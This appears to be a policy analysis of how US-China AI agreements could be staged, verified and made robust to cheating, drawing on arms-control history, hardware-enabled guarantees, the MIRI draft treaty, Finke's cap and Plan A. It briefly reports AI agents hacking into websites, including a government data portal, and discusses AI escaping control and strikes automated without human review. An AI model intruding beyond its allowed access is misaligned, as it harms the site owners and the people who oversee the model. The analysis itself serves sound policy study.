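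Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several historical disputes. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's fear of inspectors was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier teams and the security office that had concealed his weapons programmes also protected him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection partly because its military stocks were low, and it worried that France would stop believing in British protection against Germany if the French found out. A country whose AI laboratories were weaker than its allies believed might have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

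These cases show that officials took the danger seriously, but not how often it was the deciding factor. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may have caused only part of that spending.

They also conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however fast a cheater could arm, because the monitoring state would learn of cheating immediately and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This only partly applies to an AI pause, because the complying state has stopped its own research. If it needs two months to restart, it loses two months even with perfect inspection.

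### Checking a limit without exposing everything else

Vaynman and Volpe explain why the trade-off might be especially severe for AI. They classified 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and economies use them. Nuclear technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but it has few uses, so inspectors at a civilian reactor learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Drones, cyber weapons and space technology have many uses, and their military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart. States have almost never agreed to limit technologies of this kind. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to join this group and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable".

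Harack and colleagues are similarly pessimistic about AI in weapons but more hopeful about data centres. Much of the disagreement is about whether engineers can build a way to check one fact about a computation without revealing anything else.

The INF negotiations provide a precedent. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides eventually settled on narrower access. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

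For AI, Harack and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments. A computer turns data, such as the code and settings of a training run, into a short string of characters. The data's owner gives the string to the other state and keeps the data. Later, the owner supplies the data to the jointly trusted data centre mentioned in the previous section. Computers there confirm that the data match the string, then test whether the run obeyed the agreed limits. The other state receives only the result.

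Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce these strings. Another method would add new devices to a data centre's network to record commitments for all the traffic passing through. Engineers could perhaps design and install these devices in several months, while new features built into chips would take years to reach enough data centres. But Harack and colleagues say many questions remain about the network method's cost and difficulty at large scale. Several months is therefore an optimistic estimate for the devices, and a full inspection system would take longer.

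Even this scheme would reveal where the chips are, which a military might consider secret. Harack and colleagues suggest exploring data centres built into shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to undisclosed places. A simpler precaution is to build AI data centres well away from military sites. Any government can start doing this now, without a treaty.

Searching for hidden data centres can also expose a complying state's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the RAND report on six layers of verification, suggests combining satellite images, public information and suppliers' records to find suspicious buildings, then inspecting them. Inspectors could also examine declared data centres during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. But a suspicious building may turn out to be a military site with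 legitimate secrets and no forbidden AI. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could look inside and report only whether the state was complying. After the weapons inspections in Iraq, a government could reasonably worry that the third party's staff included spies.

### How fast AI moves compared with a treaty phase

The time these checks take matters more if AI changes a lot in the meantime. METR, an American research group, measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete with 50 percent success. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using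 METR's stricter standard of 80 percent success.

The gap between the United States and China is harder to measure. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This comparison relies on test scores for models that outsiders can examine, so it misses any models that laboratories in either country have not released.

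The table sets these figures against the phases of earlier treaties.

| Arms control phase | Length | Doublings of METR's task length in that time | Length as a multiple of a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF baseline inspections completed | 3 months | 0.5 to 1 | 0.4 |
| First cuts under the conventional forces treaty | 16 months | 2.5 to 5.5 | 2.3 |
| INF interim ceiling | 29 months | 4.5 to 10 | 4.1 |
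| First START I ceiling | 36 months | 5.6 to 12.3 | 5.1 |

The third column is not a forecast. Trends can slow, and METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure models on work longer than about 16 hours. Doubling the length of task a model can complete also doesn't double a country's military power. A secret programme would probably have fewer chips and researchers than an open one.

The comparison still suggests that a phase of ordinary treaty length is too long for a one-sided halt to capability research. If the United States stopped and China closed the gap by a month for every month it cheated, a phase that risked no more than a quarter of the US lead could last only about seven weeks with a seven-month lead, or one month with a four-month lead. The INF Treaty's baseline inspections alone took up to 60 days.

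Governments can, however, start limiting AI much faster than they can scrap missiles. They could order a company to stop a training run within a day. Verifying that it has stopped, and that nobody has started another run elsewhere, takes longer. An agreement could therefore use the early phases to install and test inspection equipment while research continues, and schedule the first large halt for afterward. This would protect the complying state, but both countries would be running much more capable systems by the time the halt began.

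### Chips that report and chips that block

Equipment on the chips could shorten that wait in later phases. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could report what the chip had been used for, or block computations that broke an agreed rule.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie prefer the reporting version because it lets a complying state resume at once instead of having to unlock its own chips.

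They use a simple model to compare the two. Each state values the existing balance of power at 1 and winning an AI race at *W*. Losing the race, or a catastrophe during it, is worth 0. If *c* is the chance of catastrophe and *p* is the cheater's chance of winning, complying is the better choice when

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 10 percent, a state gains by cheating only if that gives it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Suppose a cheater would have a 60 percent chance against a rival with reporting chips, which can resume at once, and an 80 percent chance against a rival with locked chips. Cheating is then worth 0.81 against reporting chips and 1.08 against locked ones, while complying is worth 1, so only the agreement with reporting chips holds. If one state cheats anyway, the complying state can expect 0.54 with reporting chips and 0.27 with locked ones.

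The argument depends on how much a government wants to win. If winning were worth 2, a 56 percent chance would be enough to make cheating attractive, and the reporting version would fail too.

Locked chips have an advantage that the model captures only roughly. When an agreement based on reporting collapses, both states can immediately use their large amounts of unrestricted compute for forbidden work. The resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than if they had to unlock their chips first. Aarne and Petrie reply that this danger may discourage cheating. In the example with a 60 percent chance of winning, raising the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 30 percent lowers the value of cheating from 0.81 to 0.63, which makes a breach less likely. But it also lowers the complying state's prospects after a breach from 0.54 to 0.42.

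Reporting alone would also not be enough if a rival could do something decisive before anyone responded. Aarne and Petrie think this is currently implausible, because with nearly immediate reports the rival might have only hours. That holds for chips inside the system, but a rival using unregistered chips at a hidden site might have months.

Locked chips could also leave a complying state worse off when the rules expire. Under one design, the major powers must all sign each update to the rules, and an update lasts perhaps three months. If they cannot agree on the next one, the chips shut down or fall back to stricter limits. An ordinary sunset clause releases the complying state when it expires, but this design could disable the state's data centres. A rival that had learned to bypass the locks could trigger this by refusing to sign.

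Aarne and Petrie would let some of the signatories extend the current rules. In a two-country agreement, a majority means both countries, so the complying state would need the power to extend the rules alone. But a cheating state could use the same power to secretly extend the old rules on some of its own chips after agreeing to stricter ones.

### Is readiness to resume also readiness to cheat?

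Reporting chips protect a complying state only if it has people and data centres ready to use. In the example from the first section, cutting the restart time from two months to nothing reduces the loss from seven months to five. The objection from the previous section is that this readiness would also let the state cheat quickly.

The objection is sometimes right, depending on whether inspectors can see a rival preparing to resume research. Suppose either side needs two months to prepare before it can resume, unless it is already prepared. The table gives the complying state's loss in months of lead.

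| What inspectors notice | Both sides stay ready | Neither side stays ready |
|---|---|---|
| Only the forbidden research, five months after it begins | 5 | 7 |
| Any cheating, five months after the first preparations | 5 | 5 |
| Preparations after one month, but research only after five | 5 | 1 |

In the first row, the rival prepares unseen, so making both sides slow to restart hurts only the complying state. In the second, the rival spends two of its five months preparing, which cancels the complying state's two-month delay. In the third, inspectors catch the rival halfway through its preparations. The rival still has a month of work left when the complying state begins its own two months, so the complying state loses only one month. If both sides had stayed ready to restart, the rival would have had no preparations for inspectors to catch.

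Building a new data centre is easy to see because it takes land, power and a great many chips. But a state that already had one serving customers could switch it to training without any change visible from outside. An agreement that leaves large idle data centres uninspected therefore makes cheating easier, and it does little to help a complying state that could resume training at inspected sites.

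The parties could instead keep their spare capacity at inspected sites, where cameras and network devices would quickly show a change of use. Either state could resume openly within days but would struggle to use the same machines secretly. A rival with a hidden data centre could cheat immediately whatever the agreement said, and the complying state's best protection would be its own ability to restart.

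Cameras cannot verify that researchers have stopped forbidden work. Researchers who stay together and work on related problems are ready to resume, but they can also discuss forbidden ideas informally. Safety research keeps many of the same skills in use, but some of its results may make models more capable. Sending the researchers away would reduce that risk, but the complying state would then have too few people who knew how to use its powerful computers when it restarted.

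## How do draft AI agreements stage their limits and plan for breakdown?

A term in an AI agreement that helps a complying state restart its research can also help a cheating one, so drafters must choose which danger to accept. Three recent proposals make different choices. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, released *AI 2040*, a story in which governments follow a course called Plan A and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The third proposal, Finke's paper on how an agreement should end, appeared the same month.

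| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Ban on large training runs and on research towards superintelligence | Shared ceiling on capability, with research made public | Cap on the compute used in training |
| First steps | Find the chips and bring them under monitoring | Declare data centres and stop new training | Impose the cap and set up a new organisation |
| Condition for easing the limit | Agreement among experts that AI can be made safe, plus other safeguards | Both governments agree to raise the ceiling | The parties accept conditions the organisation proposes |
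| Response to a breach | Sanctions, and disruption of the project if needed | Destruction of the data centres built under the deal | Mainly damage to the cheater's reputation |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice, and help in certifying that the leaver cannot build dangerous AI | Both sides lose their new data centres | 4 months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |
| Expiry | None | No fixed date | After 5 years, or 7 if extended |

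### A halt that is hard to leave

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that aims to include every country. The central limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover training on a scale that companies have already reached.

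The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would take two to four years to perform 10^24 operations, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. To do it much faster, a cheater would need a much larger hidden cluster, or many small ones working together.

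MIRI proposes building up to the full agreement in stages. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. As engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices, inspectors could visit less often and owners could use their chips more freely. The coalition would also restrict research that might let developers get around the limit with better algorithms.

Other countries have to join because the two leaders cannot keep AI development paused on their own. MIRI estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

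The exit terms follow from the same concern. Leaving would not restore the complying state's position in the race. In the earlier example, a 12-month notice period raises its loss to 17 months, and under the MIRI draft it would also have to spend those 12 months helping others certify that it could not build dangerous AI.

MIRI accepts this because it thinks a superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction no matter who built it. If that is right, a complying state gains little by restarting, and its best protection is to stop the cheater. A government that mainly fears a Chinese or American victory would probably regard the exit terms as a trap.

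Stopping a cheater is also hardest when it is the United States or China, the case that matters most. The draft's governing council starts with only those two members. They could impose sanctions on a smaller country together, but if one of them cheated, the other would have to organise the response against a member with an equal voice in running the agreement. The draft does support each country's own intelligence work, so the complying state would not depend on the council for evidence.

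### A cap with a way out

Finke assumes a weaker agreement. China and the members of NATO sign it, but none of them can shut down another's AI projects, and they comply mainly to protect their reputations. The cap slows AI development but doesn't stop it, because developers can still improve their data and algorithms.

Finke focuses mainly on when to loosen the cap. None of the earlier arms control and environmental treaties he examined specified when the whole agreement should end because it had achieved its purpose, though they did include rules for states that wanted to leave early. An AI agreement needs both kinds of rules, since most people who want a limit also want the benefits of more advanced AI eventually.

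The obvious conditions for raising the cap all have problems. If the cap rose after a period without serious AI accidents, a state that wanted to keep its rival restrained could cause one. If it rose only after countries created a joint international AI project, any country whose membership was essential could block the increase by refusing to join. An expert panel could judge whether AI had become safe, but governments might not accept the panel's view of how much risk to take.

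A technical test looks more objective, but a government could still honestly and wrongly believe that a model had passed. Finke describes one possible test, in which paid testers try to make a model produce harmful output. In the research he cites, testers spent 3,000 hours on one improved system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. But when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

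Finke's proposed cap applies from the start, and a new organisation has five years to propose terms for raising it. These terms must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If the parties cannot agree on the terms, they can extend the cap for two years or end it. Finke borrows the idea of agreeing in stages from the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they agreed on any binding limits. He reverses the order because AI is developing too fast to wait for the study.

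The five-year term gives a complying state less protection than it seems to. It is more than eight times the seven-month American lead that Finke assumes, and three times as long as a full pause lasts in Gan's baseline case. A cheater gains more slowly under a cap than under a halt, but five years is still long enough for a secret programme to erase a lead. The end date also favours whichever country is keener to race, because it can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the term to end. Finke suggests letting a subset of the signatories approve the conditions, but with only two countries that matter, this could let one of them release itself.

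He gives a more precise reason for his four-month notice period. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, although the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12. If a member gives four months' notice on the day construction starts, it is free to exceed the cap just as the data centre opens. If it takes two months to detect the construction, it remains bound for two months after the opening. Under MIRI's 12-month notice period, it would remain bound for eight months after the opening even if it gave notice on the first day.

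The member would have some time to react, because it already has data centres and the outsider would still have to train a model. But Finke had outsiders in mind, and he would leave out the withdrawal clause if none could plausibly catch up. Leaving it out would be a mistake for a state that doubts its partner, because that state would have no lawful way to withdraw if it suspected cheating but could not prove it.

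### Plan A's several pauses

The AI Futures Project wants AI to keep improving under supervision. It aims to spread changes that might otherwise come in one year over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The plan includes more than one pause, so accounts of it date "the pause" differently. *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, describes an opening stage in which each country declares its data centres and the whole world stops training new models, though companies can still run the models they have. After long negotiations, training resumes, provided that companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models.

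In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), contributor Scott Alexander describes a plan in which the United States and China raise a ceiling on AI capability together and at the same rate from the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, once AI matches the best human experts, they stop again and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. This second stop, which project leader Daniel Kokotajlo discussed with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

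The first step greatly affects how exposed a complying state is to cheating, because everything else depends on knowing where the chips are. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and electricity use, and move them to data centres that both could audit. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of the chips. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready, whereas Harack and colleagues thought states would need five years before they could verify detailed rules inside data centres.

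Continued chip production makes the missing 1.5 percent less of a problem. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold in the first three years, so if nobody hid any more chips, the hidden share would shrink to 0.015 percent of the total. The project thinks a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from those chips.

Open research lets a trailing country catch up lawfully, which gives it less reason to cheat, but it also supplies any secret laboratory with new methods. One participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement instead wanted new findings kept among vetted researchers and Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories. Another asked what would keep such a deal stable if the researchers found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. Both governments would know the method, and either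 could use it in secret.

### Data centres in the rival's reach

If the deal collapses, Kokotajlo wants both countries to end up roughly where they were before it. The scenario tries to achieve this by having each country build its new data centres next to its rival. In the passage that hardlyworking1 reproduces, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. If the deal collapses, the United States and Canada move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys them first to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. The project calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

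Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a second safeguard: the chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the rival country. Each country also holds a reserve of chips, equal to what it had before the deal, that the rival cannot interfere with.

Plan A is meant to stop a cheater from keeping its gains, but the complying state loses its new data centres too. MIRI would punish the cheater and keep every other state under the limits, whereas Finke would release the complying state from them. Because a breach of Plan A hurts both countries, the threat of losses may deter a government that cares about its economy more strongly than one that thinks it is about to win.

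### Compute that speeds up a later race

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, bases its objection on what happens if the destruction fails. The deal holds back software while compute keeps growing, so if it breaks down, both countries will race with far more chips than they would have had without it. Forethought compares this with halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

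The fear is of AI systems that improve AI software and so speed up their own development. The project estimates that ten times as much compute would make this process about five times faster. Growth in compute of *C* times therefore multiplies its speed by

5^(log₁₀ *C*).

The table applies this to Forethought's reading of the plan's figures, starting from a process that would have taken a year in 2030. The last column shows how long a cheater would need to make as much progress as in a month at the 2030 speed.

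| Year the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed compared with 2030 | Length of the whole process | Time to gain a month's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 30 days |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days | 29 hours |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours | 69 minutes |

By 2033, a complying state would need to discover the cheating and respond within 29 hours to limit its loss to a month of progress. The delays of five months and two months in the first section's example would be far too long.

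These figures depend on the factor of five. Gan assumes that four times as much compute doubles the speed of research, which makes research 10 times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040. The whole process would then take about five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040. The calculation also assumes that one side controls all the world's compute. The main point is fairly robust, though, because even at the slower speed, a complying state would have only three days in 2033 to limit its loss to a month.

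Software methods can also accumulate. Under Plan A, companies may invent and publish new methods, and regulators then decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could apply all the forbidden methods at once.

The project's main reply is that compute is easier to monitor than algorithms, because a secret laboratory can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. Extra compute also lets developers choose safer methods that would otherwise be too inefficient, such as very large models that reason in readable English. According to hardlyworking1, Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, thinks building more data centres is wise only if rapid growth has large benefits and both the checks and the mutual destruction are reliable. So the two sides agree on much of the logic and mostly dispute whether the mutual destruction is reliable.

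### Would anyone carry out the destruction?

Forethought doubts that it would be quick enough. A cheater could spend months preparing to defend its sites with airborne troops. It might also secretly disable the shutdown system on its chips, or copy its best models to a safe place just before losing the data centre. Forethought suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own sites, which would help against the troops but wouldn't prevent the copying.

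The complying state may also decide against attacking. The plan needs it to attack, or at least to threaten convincingly to do so, knowing that its own data centres will be destroyed in return, whereas nuclear deterrence works if neither side attacks. In the later years, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because a cheater could use them to rebuild. By then, these would make up most of both countries' economies.

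Forethought's figures suggest that China would have less reason than the United States to go through with the destruction. In 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, which is 57 percent of the US amount. If both fell back on their reserves, China would have only 10 percent as much as the United States. If China caught the United States cheating, it would therefore have to choose between a race it might lose and starting a later race from a much worse position. The United States would improve its relative position by destroying everything if China were the cheater.

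The threat therefore protects a complying United States better than a complying China. China would gain in other ways while the deal lasted, by closing most of the gap in compute and learning the best American methods. Forethought counts this as a drawback, because it fears that a collapse without destruction could leave China dominant and one person in control of the world. Beijing could reasonably fear the same from an American victory.

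The scenario partly solves the problem of nerve. The complying state doesn't have to want mutual ruin, because it would gain from seizing the cheater's data centres. The cheater only has to prefer destroying them to losing them, which is quite believable if soldiers have reached them, but less so if the cheater expects to win within days and thinks it can hold out that long.

A third strong competitor would complicate the arrangement further. If Europe reached the frontier of AI and put some of its sites near China and others near the United States, neither country could stop a European breakout without the other's help.

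### Host countries and false alarms

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats host countries such as Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations. In the scenario, the hosts receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy, which may well be enough to interest them in peacetime. But they would be agreeing to become the first place where two great powers confront each other in a crisis, and a Canadian government might not want to help American forces seize property it had promised to host.

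Friedman's second point is more damaging. The data centres would be valuable, exposed and, unlike nuclear weapons in submarines, impossible to hide. A government that expected an attack would be tempted to strike first to avoid losing its own, and a false alarm could set off the destruction. If the chance of a fatal mistake were 1 percent each year, the chance over ten years would be nearly 10 percent.

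The protected reserves limit the damage, since each country would still have its original chips. The project also chose exposed sites because a country that could defend its data centres might fight a war over them. It would rather have the owner recognise that resistance is useless and quickly destroy the data centres itself.

Doubts about speed and doubts about mistakes lead to opposite remedies. Forethought suggests that, as compute accumulates, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This would solve the problem of the hesitant president, but nobody would check for a false reading before the strike. A delay for human review would reduce that danger but also give a real cheater more time. Nobody has shown that any length of delay makes both risks acceptable.

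Friedman still thinks some cooperation with China is possible. He suggests smaller measures, such as notifying each other of important events, opening declared civilian data centres to limited visits, and setting up crisis hotlines. A complying state could take most of these steps without leaving its economy vulnerable to a rival.

### Who decides when to move on?

Plan A would require the two governments to keep agreeing on what researchers may do. It describes this process informally, in a line that hardlyworking1 quotes: if one country dislikes what another's researchers are doing, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it."

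This is not much for an agreement in which the two governments must repeatedly decide how far to raise the ceiling. If one wants to raise it and the other refuses, both need to know whether the old ceiling stays in force. If it does, the more cautious country has a veto, and the other may see the deal as a way of holding it back. If the ceiling lapses, the bolder country can escape the limit by refusing to compromise. Finke's proposal at least settles this, because his cap ends after five or seven years if the parties can't agree.

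Kokotajlo doesn't want a conventional treaty. His model is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials of two hostile governments were in constant contact over who would do what next. He expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to work together in the same way. Such an arrangement can adapt quickly, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But the wartime allies shared an enemy and a clear goal, and their cooperation broke down soon after they won.

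### Breakdown or a secret project?

The AI Futures Project agrees with its critics that the deal might not last. Its rough estimates are about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years, and about a 20 percent chance that a secret project would overtake the parties to the deal or come close enough to force them to respond. It thinks a breakdown would be slightly less bad than a successful secret project, but it still worries more about a breakdown because that is more likely.

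These are personal judgements, informed by a few precedents. Alexander mentions the START treaties, which lasted about three decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left within three years. If the 50 percent risk were spread evenly over the decade, the chance of a breakdown in the first three years, when compute grows a hundredfold, would be about 19 percent.

This makes the growth in compute harder to justify. The growth reduces the danger of a secret project, which the authors think is less likely, but increases the harm from the danger they think is more likely. That would be a good trade if the mutual destruction worked as planned, but if it probably wouldn't, a country worried about its exposure would do better with fewer chips.

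Forethought leans towards the reverse order, first banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Improved software would leak to secret projects more easily, and the resulting systems might reason in ways people can't read. But if this approach proved unsafe, governments could build more data centres later, whereas they would find it very hard to give up thousands of valuable ones. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall. Its argument for keeping options open is a good one for a complying state, because the hardest step to reverse would come last.

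Plan A, or something like it, has only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, by its authors' estimate. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should begin with rules for its own companies and then invite China to match them. One idea is to require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20 percent for research and development. China could refuse, but he expects American limits to slow Chinese progress too, because so much of it builds on American work. This first step would risk less than a joint pause, and the United States could reverse it on its own.

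## What conditional AI commitments exist today?

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI training or research. By late November 2026 they had three understandings about AI. None gave a complying state much protection against a rival that cheats.

| | Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
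| Form | Both governments' accounts of a summit | Lists of outcomes from both governments | Remarks by American officials |
| Stages | None | None, apart from a date for the next exchange | None announced |
| Checks | None | None announced | None announced |
| Trigger | None | An "incident", which neither list defines | None announced |
| Expiry date | None | None announced | None announced |
| What a complying state risks | Very little | The secrets in its own reports | Speed in battle |

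### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University, the presidents had agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start official AI talks, and the two teams first met in Geneva in May 2024.

A state that promises to keep humans in control of launch decisions risks little by complying, because it has good reason to do so whatever its rival does. If the rival secretly hands launch decisions to a machine, the complying state faces a greater danger of accidental attack, but automating its own weapons would only add to that danger. A reciprocity trigger would therefore do harm, because it would free the complying state to automate too, which would make both sides less safe.

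The promise is also narrow. It leaves both countries free to use AI in the systems that warn of an attack and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply follow the recommendation.

### A channel for AI incidents

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports a similar American version, which calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the name President Donald Trump prefers.

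Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

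Without a definition, neither state can easily accuse the other of breaking its word by staying silent. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. A similar AI agreement could cover any AI agent that enters the other country's power grid or military networks without permission.

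Such a case is plausible, since OpenAI has admitted that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

A state that reports incidents while its rival stays silent loses only the secrets in its reports. False reassurance could do more damage. For example, a government whose spies had broken into its rival's power grid could use the reporting channel to blame a runaway AI agent, and the rival might then delay defending itself. The two countries could reduce this risk by agreeing to hand over the agent's activity records within hours, although those records might also contain secrets.

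US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to also exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be useful to both governments even if they never used the channel.

### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

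Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

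VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but it does not mention a military pledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

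Bessent's two phrases also set different standards. If a defending force needs 20 seconds for a person to approve each shot, while its rival's machines fire at once, drones flying at 50 metres a second get a kilometre closer before that force can fire. A rule covering "any" military decision would impose that delay on the complying state. A rule covering only "major" actions probably would not, but it would also leave most automated weapons unrestricted.

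Each government can interpret the agreement to suit itself and later accuse the other of cheating, because nothing is in writing. Both also want their forces to act faster. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reported that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

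His warning points to a problem for verification. An inspector could not learn much from seeing an officer at the controls, because an officer who approves every recommendation within a second is still technically involved.

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was still a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China win the AI race.

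### The trade truce as a test

The same two governments have tried timed, reciprocal terms in trade. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Ten days later China greatly expanded its controls on rare earths, metals needed for powerful magnets, electronics and weapons. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend many of these measures, mostly for one year from 10 November.

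| China suspended | The United States suspended |
|---|---|
| The October 2025 controls on rare earths, battery technology and industrial diamonds | The extension of its export controls to affiliates of listed companies |
| 24 points of tariff on American goods, keeping 10 | 24 points of tariff on Chinese goods, keeping 10 |
| Special port fees for American ships | Port fees and other measures against China's maritime industry |
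| Its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | |
| Export controls on 16 American entities, and measures against 11 on its "unreliable entity" list | |

China also promised to resume buying American soybeans. The gallium suspension ran slightly longer than the others, until 27 November 2026.

The two sides suspended these measures but did not abolish them. According to Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026), a suspended Chinese measure can apply again if Beijing issues no new notice to extend the pause. Suspension shortens *r*, the time a complying state needs to respond, because officials have already written the restrictions. The closest equivalent in AI would be research teams and data centres that a country kept ready to restart during a pause.

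Breaches were easier to detect than a secret training run would be. An American manufacturer knows when its metals have not arrived, and customs records show how many soybeans China has bought. But a late shipment doesn't always prove a breach, because China left its April 2025 rare-earth controls in place and exporters still needed licences. According to Libnanews, suppliers to the 16 American entities must also still apply to Beijing for permission to sell them dual-use goods. A government could approve fewer licences, or take longer over them, without formally ending its suspension.

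Each side complained about the other as the first year ended. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that Bessent urged Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng to carry out the Busan commitments "fully and immediately". US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer named farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals. A former senior American official said the administration had been tracking China's promises since Busan and some officials thought Beijing had "overpromised and underdelivered". China objected to new American sanctions on two Chinese companies over oil shipments to Cuba.

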